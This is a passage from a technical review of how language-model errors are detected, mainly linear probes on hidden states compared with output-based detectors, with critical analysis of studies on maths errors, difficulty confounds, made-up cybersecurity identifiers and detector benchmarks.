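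The claim by Zhao and colleagues that output-based methods detect errors without explaining them holds for the scores themselves, but it needs qualifying. By varying the input, a checker with no access to the network can establish some dependence of the output on the input's wording, although this does not show how the wording changed the computation.

The candidate tokens offer little help with confident errors. Huang and colleagues found that in more than 35% of these errors the correct token ranked below fiftieth, so a list of ten or twenty alternatives would not have contained it. Tan and colleagues also leave the cause of self-consistent errors open, suggesting either common misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, which counts somewhat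 against the first explanation. If popular misconceptions were the main source, two models trained on large amounts of public text should share more errors, though the larger model may also have learned enough to avoid some.

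## Wrong solutions to mathematics problems, detected by linear probes

A model can give a wrong answer a probability near 1, and sampling again does not reveal the mistake if the model repeats it. The output probabilities preserve only part of the information in the hidden states, so researchers have searched the hidden states for signs of error that the output lacks, usually with linear probes. Mathematics is convenient for testing these probes because a program can compare each final answer with a reference.

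### How to build a probe

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a typical recipe:

1. Have the model write one solution to each of a set of problems, ending in a final answer.
2. Label a solution 1 if its final answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.
3. Run the model over each problem and solution, and save the last token's hidden state at several layers.
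4. At each layer, rescale every number in the hidden state to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the solutions, then fit a logistic regression to the labels.
5. Choose the layer whose probe best predicts solutions that played no part in fitting it.
6. Refit the probe at that layer on all the training problems, and test it on new ones.

The logistic regression computes p(error | h) = σ(w·h + b), where h is the rescaled hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the fitted weights were 0.8 and 0.5 with b = −0.1. Then w·h + b = 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1, and the estimated probability of an error is σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score rises with how far a state lies along that direction, regardless of its position at right angles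 to it.

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, often more than there are labelled solutions. With so many weights, a logistic regression can almost always separate its training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore add a penalty for large weights to the training objective and ignore the score on the training examples.

Choosing the layer needs similar care. Yuan and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They divided 100 training problems into five groups, fitted a probe on four of them and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been used for testing. They then chose the layer with the best average score. That average tends to be too high, because the best of several noisy scores is usually best partly by luck. Testing on new problems removes this bias.

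### What the probe detected

The 100 training problems and 200 separate problems for the final test came from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Yuan and colleagues report held-out results for five of their nine models.

| Model | Share of solutions correct | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.35 | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
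| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.76 | 0.884 | 0.852 |

The paper's headline figure of 0.95 is the best case, from the 3B model. For the other four models, the two columns differ by 0.03 to 0.19, in both directions, so estimates from 100 problems are imprecise. The highest AUROC in the paper, 0.977 for Qwen2.5-72B, is a cross-validation score with no held-out counterpart.

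On the 3B model, the probe did much better than checks that use only the output. The AUROC was 0.823 for agreement among five sampled solutions, 0.721 for the probability of "True" when the model judged its own answer, and 0.676 for the probability of the solution's tokens. When Yuan and colleagues asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the average rating was 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones. In one example, a farmer has 52 cows that each give 5 litres of milk a day, and the task is to find the total for a week. The model correctly computed 260 litres a day but multiplied by 30 instead of 7, and rated its confidence at 5. The probe's estimated probability of an error was 0.932.

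The results don't establish that the model detects its errors and conceals them, as Yuan and colleagues describe. The probe was fitted to labels that the model never saw, and extracting information from a hidden state with a classifier does not show that the model can use that information when asked for a rating.

Yuan and colleagues capped the written reasoning at 512 tokens, which may also have made some errors easy to detect. A solution cut off there has no final answer, so it counts as wrong, and its last hidden state comes from the middle of a calculation. A probe could separate such solutions from correct ones without detecting any mathematical mistake. Qwen2.5-72B solved only 33% of the problems, fewer than the 3B model, which truncation might explain. Yuan and colleagues found no significant difference in length between correct and wrong text, but they report this with their analysis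 of first steps, where a cap on the whole solution would not show up. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports the same kind of flaw in an earlier test on school word problems. There, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens, while 94.2% of the answers that a program could read were correct with a limit of 448, so many of the original "errors" were only unfinished solutions.

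The cap cannot explain results from the start of a solution. On 89 problems, Yuan and colleagues applied a probe to the 3B model's hidden state at the end of the first written step and obtained an AUROC of 0.787 (95% interval 0.634 to 0.840). A classifier that used the words of that step scored 0.590. They say that the first step captures 98% of the full solution's performance, but that percentage is relative to the full solution's 0.800 on the same 89 problems, not the headline 0.956.

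The gap between 0.787 and 0.590 is also weaker evidence of hidden information than it looks, because the probe may be using information that a better text classifier could find. The text classifier used TF-IDF, which scores each word by how often it occurs in a passage and how rare it is elsewhere, and ignores word order. Kirin compared a probe with several classifiers of the same text, using the first 48 tokens of answers to logic questions. TF-IDF had an AUROC of 0.641 and the probe 0.758, but a fine-tuned language model reached 0.770 from the text alone. The fine-tuned model's result was fragile, however, and fell to 0.523 under a slightly different rule for labelling answers.

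### Four failed repairs

If the probe's direction helps cause errors, changing it should change the solutions. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using the signal to raise accuracy. When these failed, they concluded that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The four attempts test different things, and only two intervene on the hidden states.

To steer each model as it wrote, the researchers replaced each hidden state h with h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ, where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. Setting α to 1 removes the component of the state along the probe's direction, and a larger α reverses it. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 0.53 to at most 0.56, and fell to 0.47 at α = 8. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 0.60 to at most 0.64. With 200 problems, an accuracy near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.035, so gains of this size could be due to chance.

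The steering may also have used the wrong direction. The probe's weights apply to rescaled hidden states, in which every number has the same spread. The researcher has to divide each weight by the original spread of its number to get the matching direction in the original hidden states. The simplified code printed by Yuan and colleagues omits this conversion. If the full code omitted it too, the experiment did not remove what the probe had measured.

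When the 3B model generated 12 solutions to each problem, keeping the one that the probe rated least likely to be wrong gave an accuracy of 0.62, compared with 0.56 for a random choice and 0.75 for majority vote, which takes the most common final answer. At least one of the 12 solutions was correct for 88% of the problems. On the 7B model, the probe's choices had an accuracy of 0.70, slightly below 0.72 for a random choice.

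This failure is not evidence for or against causation, because choosing a finished solution does not alter any computation. But it is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.956. A detector that ranks solutions to different problems that well should be able to pick a good solution from a dozen attempts at one problem, unless it was mostly ranking the problems rather than the solutions.

Asking the model to review its work every time lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points on both models. Asking only when the answer was wrong, with the reference answers serving as a perfect detector, raised accuracy by just 1 point. Since 40% of the 3B model's original answers were wrong, even perfect detection led it to repair only about one error in forty. Self-correction was limited by the model's ability to revise, so a better error signal would have made almost no difference.

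Yuan and colleagues call activation patching the strongest test of causation. For problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, they took hidden states from a correct solution and either substituted them for the states in a new run or blended the two. They also tried subtracting the error direction.

| Change to the hidden states | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.33 |
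| Replace with states from a correct solution | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Blend in 30% of the correct states | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Blend in 50% of the correct states | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 2 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

Accuracy was zero after a half-and-half blend, which shows that the patch stopped the model from solving problems. A hidden state encodes much more than whether a solution is going well, including which words have just appeared and which should follow. Two correct solutions can use different wording and reach the same result at different points. A state from one may therefore not fit the text of the other, and an average of two states may resemble nothing that the model normally produces. Full replacement did less damage than the blend, which fits this explanation because the replacement state at least comes from a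 real run.

A useful control would be to patch states from one correct solution into another correct solution to the same problem. If accuracy collapsed there too, the collapse would show only that the patch is destructive, not whether the error signal has a causal role.

The last two rows don't fit the conclusion well, because subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 0.33 to 0.47. All the 7B figures are multiples of 1/15 and all the 3B figures are multiples of 1/23, so the samples were probably tiny, perhaps as few as 15 and 23 problems. If so, the 7B model went from solving five problems to solving seven, and a sample that small can't establish an effect or rule one out.

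Given these experiments, nobody should expect to repair mathematical reasoning by shifting hidden states along this probe's direction. The direction may still play a causal part in errors, since an intervention can fail if it is badly aimed, too small, or too disruptive.

### Is the probe measuring difficulty?

A probe can correctly predict that a solution is wrong without detecting any error in it, because hard problems are more often answered wrongly and a problem's difficulty can be read from hidden states. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) found that linear probes on reasoning models explained 22% to 37% of the variation in difficulty among programming-contest problems, after removing the effect of solution length.

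Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, sets out the mathematics. An AUROC compares pairs made up of one correct and one wrong solution. Some pairs come from the same problem and the rest from different problems, so

AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between),

where λ is the share of pairs in which both solutions are to the same problem. A score that depends only on the problem gives every attempt at that problem the same value. All the within-problem pairs are then ties, and AUROC(within) is exactly 0.5.

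A detector can reach a high AUROC by distinguishing hard problems from easy ones, without any information about individual attempts. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in nine of ten attempts and a hard one in one of ten, and the detector gives every attempt at the hard problem the same, higher error score. Pairing each of the 10 correct solutions with each of the 10 wrong ones gives 100 pairs. The detector ranks 81 of them correctly, those that pair a correct solution to the easy problem with a wrong solution to the hard one. It ranks one pair incorrectly, and the other 18 are ties because both solutions are to the same problem. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90.

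When each problem has only one attempted solution, as in the main test by Yuan and colleagues, λ is zero. The score then includes no comparison between attempts at the same problem, so a high score could mean that the probe detected either a mistake or a hard problem.

Bulut measured how well difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct. For 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, he predicted success from the other attempts at the same problem, without using the solution or the question. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.873, although for 92% of the problems they relied on just one other attempt. He then closely reconstructed an earlier experiment that had predicted success from the first few tokens of a solution, using 128 problems with 256 solutions each. After four tokens, a hidden-state probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, but its AUROC was only 0.496 when Bulut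 compared solutions to the same problem. In that comparison, the probe stayed at chance at all ten points he tested, up to 512 tokens.

Further checks found a little information about individual attempts. Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state and then trained a probe, which reached 0.556 at 32 tokens. The signal was much stronger in three of the 22 problems that had enough correct and wrong solutions. In two of those three, the wrong solutions were several times shorter than the correct ones because the model had answered with little reasoning.

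Yuan and colleagues ran their own control for this problem. They generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared the scores of right and wrong solutions within the problems that had both, which numbered 13 to 24 per model. They report the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Model | Problems with both outcomes | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
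| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 |

The paper's text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83, which does not match its table. For the DeepSeek model, with 14 such problems, d was −0.30, so correct solutions had slightly higher error scores, though the difference was not significant. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.55 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.65, and 0.13 to about 0.54. The 3B probe would then rank about two in three pairs correctly once difficulty is fixed, instead of 19 in 20. This also explains why it chose so poorly among samples. The control used complete solutions, so it does not show that the first-step result holds once difficulty is fixed.

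Kirin's study separates the two sources of information most carefully, though only on artificial logic puzzles. It tests Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. The probe uses the first 48 tokens of answers that have not stated a conclusion by then. On the first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of those tokens.

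Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and gave the baseline facts about each one, such as the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. The baseline rose to 0.681 and the probe scored 0.683, so simple facts about the puzzle were about as useful as the hidden states for comparisons between questions. Combining the baseline and the probe gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the improvement may be zero.

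Given one correct and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe still ranked them correctly in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, compared with 52% for token probabilities and facts about the question. Kirin traced much of this success to how soon the answers stated their conclusions. In most pairs, the wrong answer went on to state its conclusion sooner than the correct one. Across all 237 pairs, the probe was right in 76% of the pairs where this happened and 52% of the others. It may have detected signs of an approaching conclusion that were also present in the text, where a TF-IDF classifier could find them and rank 75% of the held-out pairs correctly. On school word problems, the probe ranked 53% of such pairs correctly, with an interval that includes chance.

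So the difficulty of the problem accounts for much of these probes' success, but they also detect some information about the individual attempt. How much they detect depends heavily on the task and on when the researcher extracts the hidden state.

### Predicting failure before the model begins

Probes can predict whether a solution will be correct before the model writes it, which is the clearest sign that they can detect something other than mistakes. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave Qwen3-4B 444 programming tasks and saved the hidden state of the last token of each prompt. A probe on those states predicted whether the model's first program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881. To keep the choice of layer from inflating this score, Di Cicco repeated the whole selection inside the training data for each of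 50 random splits and used the test tasks only once per split.

Long prompts tend to describe harder tasks, and prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. Di Cicco therefore predicted each number in the hidden state from the prompt's length and kept only the remainder. The probe still reached 0.842, so it was measuring more than length. However, the study does not control for task difficulty, even though its tasks come in easy, medium and hard tiers. Because there was only one attempt per task, the whole result could come from ranking tasks by difficulty.

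*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a probe is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it outperforms a classifier built on features of the prompt. Such a classifier can be a strong baseline. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) also predicted success before generation, on mathematics and on programming tasks from the same source as Di Cicco's. Their best probe on the programming tasks had an AUROC of 0.91, but word counts from the prompt reached up to 0.86.

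Lugoloobi and colleagues interpret the probe's signal as difficulty for that particular model, which differs from difficulty for people. On contest problems with records of student performance, probes predicted human difficulty with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, and the model's own success rate with 0.40 to 0.64. The signal weakened when the model reasoned for longer. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This drop would be expected if the outcome depended more on what happened during the reasoning. However, a nonlinear probe still reached 0.76, so some of the information may only have become harder for a linear probe to extract.

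Lugoloobi and colleagues used their measure of difficulty to send easy problems to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models, and matched the accuracy of the best single model on a mathematics benchmark at up to 70% lower cost. But the measure is a probability of failure computed before the model generates its first token, so it cannot be used to identify a specific error in the solution, such as a wrong multiplication.

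### Checking answers during reasoning

Reasoning models write long chains of thought in which they often reach an answer, recheck it and try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these intermediate answers to build probes. They split each chain wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new attempt, and had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extract the answer from each part and mark it right or wrong. They then trained a small classifier to predict the mark from the last layer's hidden state at the end of each part. Many of the best-performing classifiers were linear.

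For a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.82 on school word problems, 0.84 on the MATH dataset and 0.67 on logic problems. The scores were well calibrated on MATH, with an expected calibration error of 0.03. Zhang and colleagues found a signal before the model had finished writing each answer. Accuracy peaked at 79% and was 14 percentage points lower a tenth of the way through. These accuracies are less impressive than the AUROC because about 77% of the intermediate answers on MATH were correct, so always guessing "correct" would almost match the peak.

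In the practical test, the model stopped as soon as the probe gave an intermediate answer a high enough probability of being right. With a threshold of 0.85, the model generated about 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy on MATH was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% when it ran to the end. Stopping after a fixed number of attempts gave an accuracy of about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe with a slightly lower threshold and a similar number of tokens.

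This need not contradict Yuan and colleagues, whose probe was of little use for choosing solutions, because deciding when to stop is a different task and can benefit from knowing only how hard a problem is. A score that was high for easy problems and low for hard ones would stop the model early where its first answer is usually right and let it continue elsewhere, which would also beat a fixed stopping point. Bulut predicts that controlling for difficulty would substantially weaken the results of Zhang and colleagues. Their data could test this, because one chain of thought can contain both right and wrong answers to the same problem.

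Hidden states can also support better selection than Yuan and colleagues achieved. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, trained a linear scorer on the hidden states of every token at every layer. It computes a score and a weight for each token and rates the solution by the weighted average. Using it to choose among 16 solutions by Llama-3.1-8B raised accuracy on MATH from 47.2% to 59.4%, while the best of seven much larger scoring models that read the text reached 53.0%. Guo, Yang and colleagues trained on 6,000 problems with eight solutions each, whereas Yuan and colleagues used 100 problems with one solution each. When solutions to the same problem have different labels, a scorer can't fit those labels from the problem alone, so training favors features that distinguish the solutions.

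These results do not show whether the scorer would beat majority vote, which takes little extra computation once the samples exist. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), the two methods had similar accuracy on factual questions. Choosing among 32 answers by probe score gave an accuracy of 0.778 on TriviaQA and 0.458 on real Google queries, while majority vote gave 0.771 and 0.492.

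### What a probe's direction reveals

Logistic regression can give large weights to parts of the hidden state that have no connection with errors, so the direction in a successful probe may differ from the model's own representation of being wrong. Suppose one number in the hidden state is the sum of an error signal and a topic signal, and a second number is the topic signal alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the topic signal and leaves the error signal. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the second number looks as important as the first, although it is unrelated to errors. Steering along this direction would alter the model's information about the topic.

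A probe can also predict its label perfectly by detecting something other than the property the label names. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that probes distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy from one layer's hidden states. The three kinds of problem also had different formats, which fully explained the separation, and causal experiments found no functional link between the pattern in the hidden states and the model's reasoning.

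The layer where a probe works best is poor evidence of where an error arose, since the error may have entered at any earlier layer. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, the best layer was 27 of 36 for Qwen2.5-3B but 8 of 32 for Phi-3.5-mini. Scores from successive reasoning steps don't reliably locate an error either. In Qwen2.5-3B, the scores of right and wrong solutions differed most at the first step, which may reflect an early mistake or a hard problem. The direction a probe learns is also partly specific to the task. Probes that Yuan and colleagues trained on mathematics scored only 0.54 to 0.55 on common-sense questions, and in the study by Zhao and colleagues, hidden-state probes were weak baselines for individual arithmetic steps.

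These studies support the first half of the claim by Zhao and colleagues. Probes on hidden states can detect with useful accuracy that a solution is probably wrong, sometimes when the output gives little sign of it, but they have not shown what the error depended on or how it arose. None of the interventions by Yuan and colleagues reliably corrected errors, and none of the seven methods Kirin tried for choosing a steering direction consistently raised the model's success.

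In the cow problem, a reader can see from the written solution that the mistake is the 30 in the second step. The probe's score of 0.932 does not identify that number, and the score would be the same if the model had multiplied by 8 and the hidden state had the same component along the probe's direction. To find out why the model wrote 30, a researcher would have to trace what raised its logit above that of 7, perhaps an association between daily quantities and months, and then test whether suppressing that contribution makes the model write 7.

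## Made-up security identifiers, and how much hidden states add to the output

A probe can detect errors well without adding any information to what the question, the answer and its token probabilities already show. Most studies of probes don't rule this out, because they compare a classifier trained on labelled answers with a single untrained score such as perplexity. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) made a stricter comparison by training one detector on many kinds of evidence from the output and the prompt, then measuring how much adding hidden states improved it.

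### The gain over a strong output-based detector

Li, Ma and Wang used cybersecurity questions because the answers can be checked against standard catalogues and reference answers. MITRE ATT&CK numbers the techniques that attackers use, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) numbers kinds of software flaw. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89. In the identifier task, a model read the name and description of an entry and had to supply its identifier. An answer counted as an error if it contained an identifier that does not exist. The other task was a four-option multiple-choice test. Qwen2.5-7B made up identifiers in 8.0% of its answers and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8%, and both chose the wrong option on slightly under a fifth of the multiple-choice questions.

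The researchers sorted the evidence outside the network into five blocks and trained a logistic regression on each. The table gives the results for Qwen.

| AUROC, Qwen2.5-7B | Identifiers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| The identifier, or the answer letter | 0.983 | 0.488 |
| Length, format and other surface features | 0.666 | 0.533 |
| Full answer, or text of the chosen option | 0.929 | 0.530 |
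| Token probabilities and agreement among samples | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| The prompt | 0.646 | 0.578 |
| All five blocks combined | 0.989 | 0.820 |
| Hidden states alone | 0.944 | 0.829 |

A further logistic regression combined the five scores into one detector. To add hidden states, Li, Ma and Wang trained a probe on a layer 70% of the way through the network and gave its score to this regression as a sixth input. They kept the other five scores and the division of the data the same. The conditional gain is the resulting change in AUROC:

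Δ = AUROC(output + hidden states) − AUROC(output)

| Model and task | Output | Output + hidden states | Conditional gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 0.0006 to 0.0028 |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 0.0014 to 0.0075 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 0.0189 to 0.0389 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 0.0447 to 0.0751 |
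| Llama, multiple choice, with the full response in the output block | 0.7689 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 | 0.0264 to 0.0515 |

None of the intervals includes zero, so hidden states improved detection. The gains on identifiers look negligible partly because there was little room for improvement. Qwen's output detector already ranked 98.9% of pairs correctly, and adding hidden states reduced the number of misranked pairs by about a seventh. On multiple choice, the reduction was between a sixth and a quarter.

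The gain from hidden states also depends on how much of the output the baseline uses. Qwen usually answered a multiple-choice question with a single letter. Llama's median response was 886 characters long, and the original baseline ignored most of it. Including this text improved Llama's baseline but hardly changed the detector with hidden states, so the gain fell by about a third.

Removing the token probabilities and sampling results had the opposite effect. Qwen's baseline on multiple choice fell from 0.820 to 0.568, and the gain from adding hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257. The detector with hidden states also fell, from 0.849 to 0.825. A study that used the weaker baseline would have reported a gain about nine times as large for a less accurate detector.

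Even the full baseline could be improved. On multiple choice, combining Qwen's five blocks gave a slightly lower AUROC than the block of probabilities and samples alone, so part of the gain only made up for that loss. The text features were TF-IDF scores for words and short strings of letters. In Kirin's study, a fine-tuned language model extracted more from the text than TF-IDF did, so a stronger text model might reduce the gain further. The gain also depends on the probe. When Li, Ma and Wang replaced Qwen's linear probe with a small neural network, the gain on multiple choice fell to 0.0045, with an interval that includes zero.

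Once a model's weights are fixed, the prompt and the tokens written so far determine its hidden states, so in one sense the hidden states can never add information to the text. A detector that could extract everything relevant from the text would gain nothing by also reading them. The conditional gain therefore measures how much more easily a particular kind of classifier can extract the relevant information once the network has processed the text.

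### Why the identifier alone gave 0.9826

In the identifier task, Li, Ma and Wang labelled each answer by checking whether its identifiers were in the catalogue, so a classifier that had memorised the catalogue could predict every label from the answer's text alone. The label also covers only one kind of mistake. If a model had answered the question about SQL injection with CWE-79, the number for cross-site scripting, the answer would have counted as correct because CWE-79 exists.

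A classifier could learn much of what it needed by memorising which identifiers in the training data were fake, because the same identifiers often appeared in the test data. Qwen's answers contained only 870 distinct identifiers, which appeared about 12 times each on average. The researchers kept all six answers to a prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data, but answers to different prompts could share an identifier. When they turned each identifier into a statement about whether it exists, about 94% of the test statements also occurred in the training data.

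The probe may have benefited from the same repetition. Its input was the average hidden state over the identifier's own tokens, which probably encodes which identifier it is. Its AUROC of 0.944 therefore does not show that Qwen's hidden states distinguish real identifiers from invented ones in general. The identifier's text scored higher than both the probe and the token probabilities. Without that result, the probe's 0.14 lead over the token probabilities would have looked like strong evidence that the hidden states contain information missing from the output.

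The data could not be split cleanly enough to test only on identifiers that never appeared in training. Linking all the answers that share a prompt or an identifier puts 99.2% of them in a single group, which leaves almost nothing to divide between training and testing. In a rougher test, Li, Ma and Wang divided the identifiers into five sets and tested on one set at a time, recomputing the labels and hidden states from that set alone. The baseline fell to 0.809, and the gain from adding hidden states rose to 0.029. Both changes would be expected if recurring identifiers had left hidden states little to add in the main test, but changing the labels also changed the prediction task.

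Extracting hidden states from the statements about each identifier raised the probe's own AUROC from 0.944 to 0.978, but raised the conditional gain only from 0.0016 to 0.0043. In practice, nobody needs a probe for this kind of error, since a program can look up the identifier.

### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

*OpenHalDet*, the benchmark by Li, Fang and colleagues, covers a much wider range of tasks, with 17 datasets that include trivia, mathematics, code, summaries and tool use. All the detectors score the same saved answers from each model. The table gives the average AUROC for each class of detector, with the best detector in that class in brackets. The figures cover all 17 datasets and are calculated from the benchmark's results for each type of task.

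| Evidence used | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output text | 0.661 (0.693) | 0.676 (0.719) | 0.606 (0.625) | 0.618 (0.627) |
| Token probabilities | 0.665 (0.684) | 0.678 (0.732) | 0.646 (0.718) | 0.652 (0.706) |
| Hidden states and similar signals | 0.659 (0.755) | 0.691 (0.784) | 0.650 (0.757) | 0.658 (0.757) |

On average, detectors that use hidden states were barely better than those that use probabilities, and on the smallest model they were slightly worse. But individual methods varied widely, with hidden-state detectors scoring from 0.567 to 0.755 on that model. The best hidden-state detector beat the best output-based detector by 0.04 to 0.06 on every model.

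This lead may come from training as well as access to hidden states. The probability scores in *OpenHalDet* need no training. SAPLMA, the best hidden-state detector on the two 8B models, is a classifier trained on labelled answers. MIND, the best on the other two models, also needs training, though not with human labels. In the study by Goldshtein and colleagues, training on labelled answers greatly improved output-based detection too, so part of the lead might disappear if the output-based detectors in *OpenHalDet* were trained the same way.

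The value of hidden states also varied by task. On tool use with Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for perplexity. On summaries, no detector exceeded 0.70 with any of the four models.

Semantic entropy's average AUROC on question answering was between 0.59 and 0.66 in these tests, far below the 0.79 in the study by Farquhar and colleagues. Li, Fang and colleagues drew five samples per question instead of ten and included multiple-choice and reading questions, but the results do not show which difference mattered.

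Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium*, a meta-study of detectors and benchmarks, that a detector's score depends on the benchmark as well as the detector. Two scores are directly comparable only if the benchmarks use largely the same definition of an error, unit of judgment, labeling and scoring methods, and examples. Some benchmarks contain errors that models made in normal use. Others contain errors that researchers provoked, for example by withholding a passage the model needed, or inserted into correct text. A detector that performs well on inserted errors may have learned to recognize signs that the text was altered.

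Their own experiment shows how much the scoring rule can affect the score. They used texts in which several annotators had marked the false passages, and treated one annotator's marks as a detector's predictions. In 376 cases, those marks lay inside larger regions that the other annotators had marked. The average score for these cases was 0.03 under a rule that required identical boundaries, 0.61 under a rule based on shared characters, and 1.00 under a rule that accepted any mark inside a marked region.

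Likewise, in the cybersecurity results, Qwen's probe scored 0.944 on identifiers and 0.829 on multiple choice, but the difference does not show that its hidden states are more informative about invented identifiers than about wrong choices. The conditional gain is easier to interpret because both detectors are evaluated on the same questions and labels, but it can also change with the benchmark.

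### Using a probe on a new task

If hidden states contained one general signal of error, a probe trained on one task should work on others. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) found that whether probes transferred depended on the skill involved, and concluded that there may be no universal signal of truthfulness. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the pattern by saying that probes transfer between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but fail between dissimilar ones. According to Li, Ma and Wang, the probes in *Language Models Know More Than They Show* also generalised little better than a baseline that used the output logits.

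To look for the reason, Armstrong and colleagues examined the directions. They averaged the difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers to 50 science exam questions from the ARC dataset, which gave them a single direction. On other tests, they scored each option by how far its hidden state lay along this direction and chose the option with the highest score. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the option the model gave the highest probability.

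| Test | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| World history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| Chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| TruthfulQA, which tests for confident falsehoods | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

A direction fitted to TruthfulQA raised accuracy on it by 38 to 45 points, so these models' hidden states contained useful information that the science direction did not capture. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failures to the angles between directions. The directions for science, biology and TruthfulQA were nearly at right angles in most models, and they take this as evidence that a model represents several kinds of correctness separately.

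However, the angles do not explain the successes. In the small Qwen model, the science and biology directions were also nearly at right angles, with a cosine below 0.16, yet the science direction raised accuracy on biology by 20 points. In 1,536 dimensions, many different directions can separate the same answers, and noise in estimates from 50 questions makes the directions look less alike. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports a similar result for classifiers that use only a few neurons of Gemma 3 4B, each trained on one of three sets of factual questions. The selected neurons overlapped only partly, but every classifier performed above chance on the other two sets.

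The format of an answer can matter as much as its subject. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each trivia question and used the science direction to choose one. The chosen answers were right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's greedy answers, although at least one of the five was right for 46.7% of the questions. They attribute the failure to wording, since the exam answers were short phrases and the model's answers were often longer sentences. Anyone who uses a probe therefore needs to test it on answers similar in subject and format to those it will check.

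### Reading a second model's hidden states

A probe normally uses the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses a different model, called the observer, to detect responses that make claims unsupported by the passages retrieved for the question. The observer reads the passages, the question and the finished response, but generates no text. A linear probe takes the observer's hidden states from a middle layer, averaged over the tokens of the response, and estimates the probability that the response is unsupported.

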